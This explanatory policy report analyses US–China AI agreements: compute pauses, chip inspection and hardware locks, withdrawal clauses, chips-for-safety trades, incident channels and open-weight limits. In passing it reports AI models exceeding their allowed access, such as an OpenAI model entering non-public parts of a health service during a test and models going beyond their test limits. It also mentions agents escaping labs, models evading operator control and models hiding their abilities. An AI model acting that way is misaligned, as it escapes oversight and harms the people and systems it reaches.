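Monitoring could also get harder as the pause goes on, because better algorithms would let a secret project use fewer chips. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding hidden facilities would be the first safeguard to fail, while chip tracking and controls on known sites would last longer. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Gan keeps the cost of each finding constant, so accounting for this problem would make the end date earlier.

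### Enforcement by inspection or by hardware

Governments could instead build the limits into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip. In an inspection-based deal, the processor would only report what the chip had done, and governments would respond to violations themselves. In a hardware-enforced deal, the chip would not run banned work. Changing the rules would require digital signatures from all or most of the governments in the deal.

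Aarne and Petrie expect inspection to be more stable than hardware enforcement in most cases, because the first country to defect would gain less. If inspectors catch a violation, the other side can restart at once, so the first defector's chance of winning the race stays close to one half. Hardware locks would stop either government from restarting just by deciding to, but if one secretly found a way around them, it could use its own chips while its rival's stayed locked. It could even withhold its signature to stop the rival from unlocking them.

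In a simple model, a country gains by breaking the deal if defecting first gives it a large enough chance of winning the race. Keeping to the deal is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing and a catastrophe are both worth 0. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the country that defects first otherwise wins with probability w, the expected value of defecting is 1.5 × 0.9 × w. This is more than the value of keeping to the deal if w is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%.

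The paper acknowledges that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the first threshold would fall from 74% to 68%. The same arithmetic applies to a country deciding whether to sign. One with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.08 from racing, so it would reject an equal deal unless it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17% or received something extra.

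A weakness of inspection is that both countries keep large stocks of unrestricted chips, all of which they can use for banned work immediately if the deal collapses. The resulting race could be faster and more dangerous than the one the deal interrupted. Hardware limits would slow such a collapse, since a country that left openly would have to make new chips without the locks.

Whether inspection or locked chips are better depends on how quickly a breakout could give a country a decisive advantage. If that would take months, inspection leaves time to respond without exposing either side to a sudden failure of the locks. If it would take only hours, detection would come too late and locked chips would be the better protection. Aarne and Petrie did not find such a fast breakout plausible in 2025. It would become more plausible if a pause lasted until both countries had far more compute than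 they needed to pass the frontier.

Locks would also take years to cover most chips, because they would come with new hardware. Countries would have to register and monitor older chips, so a hardware-enforced pause would at first depend on inspectors too.

### Expiry and renewal

In Gan's simulation, a longer pause makes AI much safer if it holds. An all-out race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A mutual pause reduces this to 27% if it lasts 12 months, 7% if it lasts 24, and 2.3% if it lasts 36. These figures assume that the danger ends once the first country finishes developing its AI. If the follower's project continues and remains dangerous, the risk is still 79% after a 24-month pause.

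A short pause is easier to keep. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch up, so it cannot overtake before a 12-month pause ends. The governments could then renew the deal for another 8.6 months, and after that for six to seven months. But this works only if neither side counts on renewal. A follower that expects the leader to renew can start its secret project during the first term and overtake during the second.

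Finke proposes a longer agreement, lasting five years, but it would cap only training compute, so AI could keep improving in other ways. During those five years, a new international organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and social disruption. If the parties could not agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

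Finke leaves open the conditions for relaxing the limit because nobody can yet specify when it would be safe to continue. A council of experts might judge the risks differently from the governments that appointed it. A rule that relaxed the limit after a period without AI accidents would give anyone who wanted to keep the limit a reason to cause an accident.

A known end date creates problems too. Companies that expect the limit to lapse can spend the last months preparing to restart and time their lobbying to influence the renewal decision. An extension would need both governments' consent, so either could end the deal by refusing. The government that expected to do better in a new race would therefore have more bargaining power as the date approached.

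### Withdrawal

Most arms control treaties also let a party leave early, usually by claiming that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), such clauses can attract members because they insure a state against changes in its circumstances, and because a long notice period protects it from another member's sudden exit.

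Earlier treaties varied widely in their terms:

| Treaty | Duration | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | No country has withdrawn, but the Soviet Union cheated |
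| START (1991) | 15 years | 6 months | It expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |

Finke recommends four months' notice, based on a scenario in which a country outside the deal threatens to catch up. The country was far behind but has just acquired enough chips to train a model at the ceiling, and it has started building a data center for them. Members need to be free to resume before the data center is finished, which could take as little as four months. A longer notice period could leave them bound while the outsider overtook them. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. By the same reasoning, faster construction would require an even shorter notice period.

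If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because such clauses have led to disputes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Many members still do not recognize the withdrawal.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has no end date and requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that year, the country must give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

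These terms would deter a small country better than the United States or China. A government that wanted to leave in order to race would be unlikely to destroy its chips first, and threatening to attack a nuclear power's data centers has the same problems as MAIM. Between two rivals, notice of withdrawal is mainly useful because it lets both restart on the same day, so the country that gives notice gains only from what it prepared beforehand.

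Requiring notice of withdrawal doesn't stop a country from cheating secretly while it remains a member, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft leaves out stronger barriers that its drafters mention. Each government could have a switch that permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, or chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working. Either system would let a government that caught its rival cheating stop the project instead of racing to keep up. But the government could also threaten to shut down the other country's AI in a dispute over something else. Aarne and Petrie warn that parties whose approval the chips needed could hold the whole system hostage.

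## Trading chips for safety, or acting in parallel

A limit that treats both countries equally may still leave one worse off. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the country that is behind refuses an equal pause, although the leader would gain enough from it to compensate its rival. Negotiators can arrange compensation by adding a second issue to the talks, as they did in 1921, when Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for limits on Pacific bases. For AI, the most widely discussed compensation is easier access to American chips.

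### How linkage creates or destroys a range

Suppose Washington wants Chinese developers to test every frontier model for dangerous abilities and hold back the ones that fail. The invented values below compare each concession with no deal:

| Concession | Value to Washington | Value to Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| China tests its models and holds back failures | 10 | −4 |
| The United States eases chip exports | −5 | 8 |
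| Both together | 5 | 4 |

Beijing would refuse the testing rule by itself, and Washington would refuse to ease exports by itself, but both would accept the two together. Washington could also offer money instead of chips, which economists call a side payment. Any payment between 4 and 10 in exchange for the testing rule would leave both better off. But if Washington lost 12 instead of 5 by easing exports, the package would leave it 2 worse off and there would be no deal.

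Linkage can also eliminate a bargaining range. Suppose a different rule is worth 3 to each government, so both would sign it, but Beijing refuses to sign anything until American arms sales to Taiwan stop. If Washington values continuing the sales at 8, the combined deal is worth −5 to it, and both governments lose a rule they wanted. Larger packages are more fragile for the same reason. If a deal covers five subjects, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of causing a quarrel that ends the whole deal, the deal has a 41% chance of collapsing in its first year.

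Such quarrels have stopped talks before. China suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022 (Kimmel, *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*). In November 2026, however, a dispute over chips did not stop Trump and Xi from discussing AI. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced its new chip rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Two days later the two leaders met in Shenzhen. They left the chip dispute unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but Bessent still returned with the understanding on military decisions.

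Beijing also held back afterwards. In 2024 it had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for earlier chip controls, but later suspended the ban as part of the trade truce. On 24 November it extended the suspension, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told the newspaper that Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce but retained a "re-escalation switch".

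That separation may not last. The truce's main terms expire on 10 January, and an American investigation into Chinese manufacturing could bring new tariffs. Bessent and He Lifeng handle both the trade talks and the AI talks, so they would have fewer occasions to discuss AI if the trade talks broke down.

### Chips for safety

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in an interview with The Wire China that export controls had failed to stop China from building powerful AI. He said Washington should therefore consider loosening them in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

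China could gain a lot of computing power if chip controls were relaxed. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to the newsletter Transformer. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented overseas data centers and another 7% from smuggled chips, The Straits Times reports. The November rule threatens the rented share, so relaxing that rule alone might be a valuable concession. Tencent has since announced a delay to its next model, and an analyst quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) attributes the delay to the controls.

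But Beijing may not want the chips that Washington would find easiest to offer. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that Chinese officials see dependence on American chips as a weakness that Washington could exploit at any time. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong support this view. Chipmaking tools might interest Beijing more because they would help China supply itself, but for the same reason, Washington would probably find them the hardest concession to make.

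Another obstacle is that Washington cannot take chips back once it has delivered them. Suppose following a safety rule would lose Beijing 2 units of value a year for five years, and Washington compensates it with chips worth 12 units at the start. Beijing gains 2 units if it keeps the deal, but once it has the chips, it would be better off by 2 units a year if it broke the rule. Washington could instead send chips worth 3 units each year, after checking that Beijing had complied. Beijing would then gain 1 unit a year by continuing to comply. After the last shipment it would have no such reason to comply, so the shipments would have to continue for as long as the rule did.

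Rented computing power is easier to withdraw, because the owner of an overseas data center can cut off a Chinese customer at once. China would keep any models it had already trained there but lose the use of the chips. The November rule restricts this kind of access, even though it would be the safest for Washington to trade.

Trading chips for safety in installments would require Beijing to trust Washington, and American policy on chips has changed often. Washington banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then licensed them in August 2025 for 15% of the revenue. That December, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which is nearly six times as powerful, for a 25% share, according to the think tank FDD (2025). The November rule followed less than a year later. Congress may also limit what a president can promise. MacCarthy reports that the Senate's version of the annual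 defense bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over advanced chip exports.

The two licensing decisions show that Trump is willing to trade chip access, so far reportedly for money. Once Washington has sold access, it can no longer offer that access in exchange for a safety commitment.

### Why many Americans want chips kept out

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, concludes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. If Washington eased the controls, it would have to hope that China kept its promises and did not use its stronger AI against the United States.

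McGuire would instead tighten the controls and hold talks only on safety. He estimates that this could widen the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing might then accept limits on its own AI in return for even modest limits on American AI, and it would be more afraid of getting caught cheating. Bessent made a similar argument in May, saying that China would not be having the same discussions if it were far ahead.

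The plan would worsen Beijing's alternative to a deal but improve Washington's. A United States two years ahead might see no reason to slow down. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA Group also warns, in a post quoted by Domino Theory, that a strategy openly aimed at holding China back will make technical talks harder.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, also rejects trading chips for safety, but thinks China is more interested in safety than it was in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to his company's. If China will do such work for its own reasons, Washington does not have to trade chips for it.

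In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also want to keep chips out of the safety talks, and they specifically oppose offering chips in return for limits on Chinese open-source models. Yet MacCarthy disagrees with McGuire about chip controls, calling them "a policy of the past". Leaving chips out lets people with opposite views on the controls support the same talks.

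Another objection, raised by Sheehan (2026) in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, is that safety work done as a favor to a rival will be half-hearted. This is convincing for work whose quality outsiders cannot judge, such as research into whether a model is hiding its abilities. It is less convincing for a cap on training runs, because inspectors could check whether a developer had exceeded the cap, whatever its motives.

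### The Chinese case for including them

Chinese officials have repeatedly linked the export controls to the wider US-China relationship. They reportedly raised the controls in Geneva, according to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024). *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that, after the November rule, Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. The Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents. Kimmel also cites a Chinese state media article that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a "geopolitical blockade".

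These are complaints rather than offers, so they do not show what Beijing would give in return for easier access to chips. But the argument behind them is reasonable, since export controls already limit Chinese AI and China never agreed to them. If the two governments added a shared limit and left the controls in place, Chinese developers would face two sets of restrictions and American developers one.

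Washington also defends the controls partly as protection against Chinese misuse of AI. That reason would be weaker if China accepted safeguards against such misuse and inspectors could verify them. American officials could reply, correctly, that the controls also protect a military and economic lead, but this would support Beijing's claim that the controls are about more than safety.

Whether to trade chips for safety may depend on the commitment. Both countries have their own reasons to want incident alerts and better tests, so adding chips to those talks would mostly create another way for them to fail. But a cap on training would require China to give up progress while it was behind, so it would probably want something in return. Kimmel thinks export controls should stay in the economic talks, where officials already discuss them. The presidents could still link chips and safety in a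 final agreement without making every technical meeting depend on chips.

### Defensive models and shared benefits

Washington could also offer access to AI models that find security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. It kept the model from the public but let selected organizations, eventually 150 in 15 countries, use it to protect their systems. The original group included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

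Such access could help Chinese banks and power companies defend themselves, but the same model could find flaws in American systems. MacCarthy and Schonander want the subject off the agenda and quote Triolo's description of it as "politically radioactive". The United States could share fixes instead of access to the model. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest that the US government pay to fix flaws in open-source code, which would protect users in both countries. Kimmel asked seven former American officials to rate 12 topics for the AI talks, and using new models to fix open-source software was one of only two they rated more than 50% feasible.

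Medical and scientific advances are another possible benefit to share. They would be hard to trade for a specific commitment, because once a laboratory publishes a cure, Washington cannot easily withhold it from China alone. But a believable promise to share them would make coming second in AI less disastrous, and so make a mutual pause easier to keep.

### Assurances about how a leader would use its power

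A country that falls behind in AI may fear for its survival as well as its share of the benefits. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. The paper is mainly about preventing an attack on the United States, but such assurances might also make Beijing more willing to accept a limit that left it behind.

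But an aggressive government would make the same promise. In the paper's model, a public promise restrains such a government only if it would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain from domination. If domination is worth 100 and the government would lose 20 in reputation by breaking the promise, it still gains 80. Spending money up front to show good faith does not help either, because an aggressive government would spend the same amount to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable.

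Patell and Guest identify two further problems. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A government's intentions can also change, either because voters replace its leaders or because power changes those leaders.

But assurances can be useful without being fully convincing. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 60% chance that AI can give one country overwhelming power, a 70% chance that the United States would then get it first, and an 80% chance that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese government. Multiplied together, these estimates put the overall risk at about 34%. If Beijing rates the harm from defeat at 100 and the harm from launching a preventive attack at 30, attacking is its better option when it puts the risk above 30%. Assurances that lowered the last estimate from 80% to 60% would reduce the overall risk to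 about 25%, and Beijing would wait.

Some of the paper's proposed assurances are fairly ordinary. Congress could tighten its control over first strikes and covert action, and AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. A more radical idea is to keep many American AI chips in a country that Washington has little control over. American companies would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. To avoid that loss, Washington would have to capture the chips at the same time as it attacked its rival. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

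Brundage and Werner make a simpler case for reassurance. If Chinese leaders believed that Washington did not intend to use AI to undermine their rule, they would have more room to take precautions. If they believed the opposite, they might cut corners on safety or even go to war. Washington would give up little by stating that it has no such intention, but Beijing might doubt the statement for that reason.

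### Parallel action without a bargain

Sheehan proposes that the two countries pursue "AI safety in parallel", without bargaining for now. Each would adopt safeguards for its own security, whatever the other did, and they would share methods through official talks and unofficial meetings between experts, known as Track II dialogues. MacCarthy and Schonander endorse the approach and see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a possible model. They argue that each government decided independently to keep humans in control, so the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it.

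The exchanges could cover tests for whether a model can help someone design a pathogen or evade its operator's control. Some of this knowledge could also make models more capable. Sheehan would share a technique, even with an adversary, if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Singer would not share specialist biological data or the methods testers use to make models reveal sensitive information. China could contribute its experience with regulation, including mandatory registration and testing of models.

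Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other's promises. But detailed discussions can show whether officials understand a risk and have worked on it, so each side is less likely to assume the other is ignoring safety. This approach should also survive disputes better than a bargain would. If a dispute over Taiwan stopped the meetings, each country would still have its own reasons to keep its safeguards.

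Parallel action works best against dangers that a country would want to reduce anyway, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons or faulty AI damaging its power grid. Suppose protection from such a danger is worth 4 to a country, but developing a good test for it would cost 5. If another country shares its method and this lowers the cost to 3, the test becomes worthwhile without any bargain.

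Chinese open-weight models are a harder case because a developer that withholds a dangerous model gives up users around the world, while much of the protection goes to people in other countries. Beijing may therefore do less than Washington would like. MacCarthy and Schonander favor discussing ways to make open models safer without pressing China to restrict them.

Parallel action fails when restraint leaves a country worse off unless its rival does the same. Suppose a 90-day delay brings a country safety worth 4 but loses it 2 in postponed products. If its rival keeps working, the country also loses ground worth 6. It ends up 4 worse off if it waits alone, but each country ends up 2 better off if they wait together. Each should therefore wait only if the other does, but under parallel action neither can make its delay conditional on the other's.

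In Roussel and colleagues' model, a government that fears catastrophe enough will pause whatever its rival does, but this takes much more fear than sustaining a mutual pause. Between those two levels of fear, a pause depends on each government expecting the other to comply, and exchanging testing methods would give them little reason to expect that. Sheehan acknowledges that parallel action may not be enough, and MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines and limits on releasing models only after the two sides had gradually built some trust.

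## Commitments that need little inspection

Commitments on incident alerts, human control of weapons, action against misuse and shared testing methods need few or no inspectors, so they are easier to agree on than a limit on training. But a promise that nobody needs to check may commit both governments only to what they would have done anyway.

### What experts consider feasible

Kimmel, a former US diplomat, had 13 people rate 12 possible topics for the AI talks from 1 to 5 on value (importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI) and feasibility (the chance that official talks would make real progress). Seven of the raters were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other six worked on AI safety or in Track II dialogues.

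Both groups thought cooperation on these topics was valuable, but they disagreed about how much was possible. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent. The topics rated highest on feasibility and value combined were weapons of mass destruction that AI might help someone build, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

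A poll of 13 people cannot show much. If ratings typically vary by about a point from person to person, the average of seven ratings has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, even in a random sample. The two groups' averages would have to differ by about 1.2 points to make chance an unlikely explanation. The sample was not random, since Kimmel found the officials through personal contacts and the others through contacts and referrals. The officials were also all American, so their ratings are at best informed guesses about what Beijing would accept.

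*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents, collected in April 2024, and graded how far the two countries' views overlapped. The overlap was strong on making AI reliable, telling users how it works and using AI to improve safety. It was only moderate on testing and on dangerous capabilities, although the two sides agreed fairly well about chemical and biological weapons.

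Kimmel took some of the poll's topics from this paper, so the two lists are not independent. Still, the ratings and the documents both favor work on chemical and biological threats and the use of AI to fix software. The American half of the comparison is out of date because it relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues also acknowledge that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable. Both countries want reliable AI products, for example, but would probably pursue them without talks.

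### Incident alerts

By mid-November, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel they agreed on in September, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no working criteria for when a country should take an AI incident to other governments, so the two governments had no ready-made standard to copy.

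*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, contains the most detailed public design. Alerts would be voluntary and would contain technical facts rather than accusations. Civilian agencies would run the channel and use it regularly for routine exchanges, so that it would still work in an emergency. It would cover accidents, theft and misuse by non-state groups, but not attacks that clearly came from the other government.

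Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a sudden event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Few of the accidents in 2026 would qualify. In June, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during a test, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. A lower threshold would cover more such cases, but companies would have to report more embarrassing events, and officials would receive more alerts, some of which they might ignore.

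Both sides have reasons to want the channel. An AI agent that escapes from an American laboratory and damages a Chinese network could look like an attack, and the reverse could also happen. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that went beyond the limits of their tests this summer, together with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Elmgren and Koh think this similarity in perceived risk is the best protection against Beijing demanding concessions for taking part.

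The channel costs little money, but an alert may reveal what a secret model can do. The other government also has to believe the alert. Suppose an American AI agent damages a Chinese power grid, and Beijing initially sees a 50% chance that Washington did it deliberately. Washington would send an alert after 90% of accidents, but would also send a false one to disguise 30% of attacks. An alert then lowers Beijing's estimate to 25%, while silence raises it to about 88%. If Washington would disguise 90% of its attacks, an alert would leave Beijing's estimate at 50%.

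An alert is therefore more convincing if it includes something an attacker would not hand over, such as instructions for stopping the agent. A channel could also make things worse, because if a real alert fails to get through, the other side may take the silence as evidence of an attack.

The record of US–China hotlines makes this a serious worry. The two countries set up a line between their leaders in 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries in 2008. According to Elmgren and Koh, American calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001. During the Chinese balloon incident in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach China's defense minister on the military link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Calls on that link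 also normally require 48 hours' notice.

Faster equipment would solve only part of this problem. The United States and the Soviet Union created their hotline in 1963 because ordinary diplomatic messages had been too slow during the Cuban missile crisis. Lawfare notes that the Soviet embassy in Washington had relied on a telegraph runner. But Beijing seems to leave calls unanswered partly to show displeasure. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, it suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues along with the climate talks.

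Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political disputes often disrupt military contacts first. The Lawfare article proposes covering both civilian and military AI. A civilian channel seems more likely to survive a dispute, but its staff would need a quick way to reach the generals who might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack.

In one lasting military dialogue, American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 under an agreement on safety at sea, although China cancelled the meetings in 2022 and resumed them only in 2024. Godek and Elmgren use it as a model for AI in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They propose regular meetings to define incidents, share information, agree on how to send alerts and review incidents afterwards. They think such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful.

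Since alerts would be voluntary, a government could withhold one without breaking the agreement, and the other side would find out only by tracing the incident itself. The channel could still give governments a reason to improve reporting at home, because they cannot report accidents that their companies have hidden from them. Elmgren and Koh say that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped. Rules requiring laboratories to report serious accidents within hours would show that a government took the channel seriously, as would regular test calls that the other side answered.

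### Human control of weapons

The 2024 promise by the United States and China to keep humans in control of nuclear launches requires almost no sacrifice from either government, since for now it mostly describes what they would do anyway. Neither has a good reason to let software make that decision, because one false alarm could lead to its own destruction. The promise is also nearly impossible to verify, because satellites cannot show whether a person or a program gives the final order, and a breach might become visible only after a launch.

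A promise not to automate nuclear launches could have some effect in the future. A government that suspects its rival of automating its nuclear response has a reason to speed up its own, and repeated discussions between officers might reduce that suspicion. The promise also rules out openly using an automatic launch system as a deterrent. Such a system deters only if the enemy knows about it, but a government that announced one would be admitting it had broken its word.

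Both militaries would give up more under the understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen, because it also covers conventional war, where a faster decision can win a battle. In Faisal (2026), *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, Bessent says AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That wording doesn't specify how much a human has to do. Both governments could truthfully say that a human was involved even if a system proposed 120 targets an hour and one officer had to approve each. The officer would have 30 seconds per target, which is enough time to approve it but rarely enough to find out whether it is a hospital.

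Other countries are trying to write more precise rules. On 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a nonbinding agreement. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that meet several conditions, including that nobody can stop them once they are running. Agreement on nuclear launches is therefore little evidence of what either country would accept for drones.

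Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposes an official dialogue on military AI as the next step after the 2024 statement. The dialogue could start with rules about what machines do rather than who controls them. For example, if both navies agreed to keep armed drones a certain distance from each other's ships, the crews would see any violation themselves. Such a rule could change behavior without giving inspectors access to command systems.

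### Misuse by terrorists and criminals

Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that arms control has mostly dealt with states that threaten each other. Terrorists with a biological weapon would threaten both the United States and China. In May, Bessent announced a protocol on non-state groups, which Lawder (2026) describes in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* as a set of best practices. The protocol was not public by the end of November.

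A useful protocol might require developers to test whether a model helps people make weapons, and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Xiao also suggests listing unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and infrastructure that both sides would protect, and working together against fraud and deepfakes. Developers would have to pay for safeguards and sometimes delay a product. In return, each country would be safer from groups that used the other's models.

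Biology is the easier subject because an epidemic would cross borders and both countries have already renounced biological weapons. Yet they may understand the danger differently. Siddiqui and colleagues found that one 2024 draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft did not. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", a heading that also covers gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order instead addressed how much more an AI model would help someone build a weapon than the internet already does.

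Cyberattacks are harder because both governments carry them out. Each wants criminals to have weaker hacking tools but to keep the best ones for its own spies. Siddiqui and colleagues found that documents from both countries mention the risk of AI helping people write malware or attack networks, but the American ones also mention the risk of improving rival states' cyber capabilities. Washington is therefore unlikely to share its best methods for testing what a model can do in a cyberattack.

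Beijing and Washington already tried a cyber pledge during Xi's visit in 2015, when they promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets to help its companies. The next year, the security firm FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had fallen, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, over a year before the pledge. In 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was breaking the agreement. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither government trusted the other to judge "intent". Stolen aircraft designs can help both an air force and an airliner manufacturer, so proof of the theft may not show that it was meant to help companies, which is what the pledge banned.

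A protocol on non-state groups could fail in the same way if it banned only "knowingly" helping criminals. Governments sometimes tolerate hackers or hire them as contractors, and each government would deny knowing about the activity the other complained of. A promise that every developer will run a particular biological test before release is easier to judge. Foreign officials could repeat the test on any model they can download, and look for missing safeguards in any model they can use online.

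### Open-weight models

The most difficult question about misuse is whether to limit the release of open-weight models. A breach would be obvious at once, because it would consist of publishing the weights. But people around the world could copy them within hours, and no government could recall the copies. Even with perfect monitoring, the limit would fail the standard of timely detection, because any response would come too late.

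Someone would therefore have to review the model before release. Washington would have to rely on Chinese reviewers, but it could check their past decisions by testing each model they had approved. A record of safe releases would give Washington a reason to trust the next decision, although a single mistaken approval could still be impossible to reverse.

China would give up much more by accepting limits on release, because its developers use open weights to win users abroad. Some also see openness as a safety measure. Siddiqui and colleagues cite a paper in which the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai, argues that wide access to language models helps people defend themselves against harm. Trust is also low. According to Xiao, US officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese open-weight models, while a Chinese government database listed a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba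 then banned its staff from using Claude.

A short delay would be easier to accept than a ban. Barry estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity, so defenders with access to the closed models have about that long to fix the flaws those models find. If developers waited three months before publishing the weights of a strong hacking model, defenders would have nine or ten months. The delay would help less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and better disease monitoring usually take longer than that. For those dangers, the two governments might agree to withhold the weights of any model that failed a specific test and let customers use it only through the developer's servers.

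Even a narrow rule would burden mainly Chinese companies. To balance it, Washington could commit to protecting American laboratories' unreleased weights, since criminals could use stolen weights as freely as published ones. Siddiqui and colleagues found that calls for protection against such theft already appeared in documents from both countries. Better security would cost American companies money and make their work less convenient, but it would also protect their lead. Beijing might therefore think Washington should do it anyway and still ask for compensation.

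Beijing has shown some sign of wanting more control over how AI spreads. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control list, saying they wanted to address the risk that AI might escape control or spread improperly. It is unclear whether publishing weights online would count as an export, and the proposal may have more to do with keeping valuable technology in China than with terrorism. A general limit on open weights probably has no bargaining range at present, but a rule covering only models that fail a biological test might have one.

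### Shared methods for testing models

The two governments could exchange testing methods without agreeing to limit any model. Bessent expected the dialogue to include such an exchange, although China's public summary did not mention it. Xiao recommends a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare tests, pre-release safety expectations and ways of classifying risks. Xiao also says meetings in third countries would help, because Chinese and American researchers now have few chances to meet and may fear trouble with future travel if they do.

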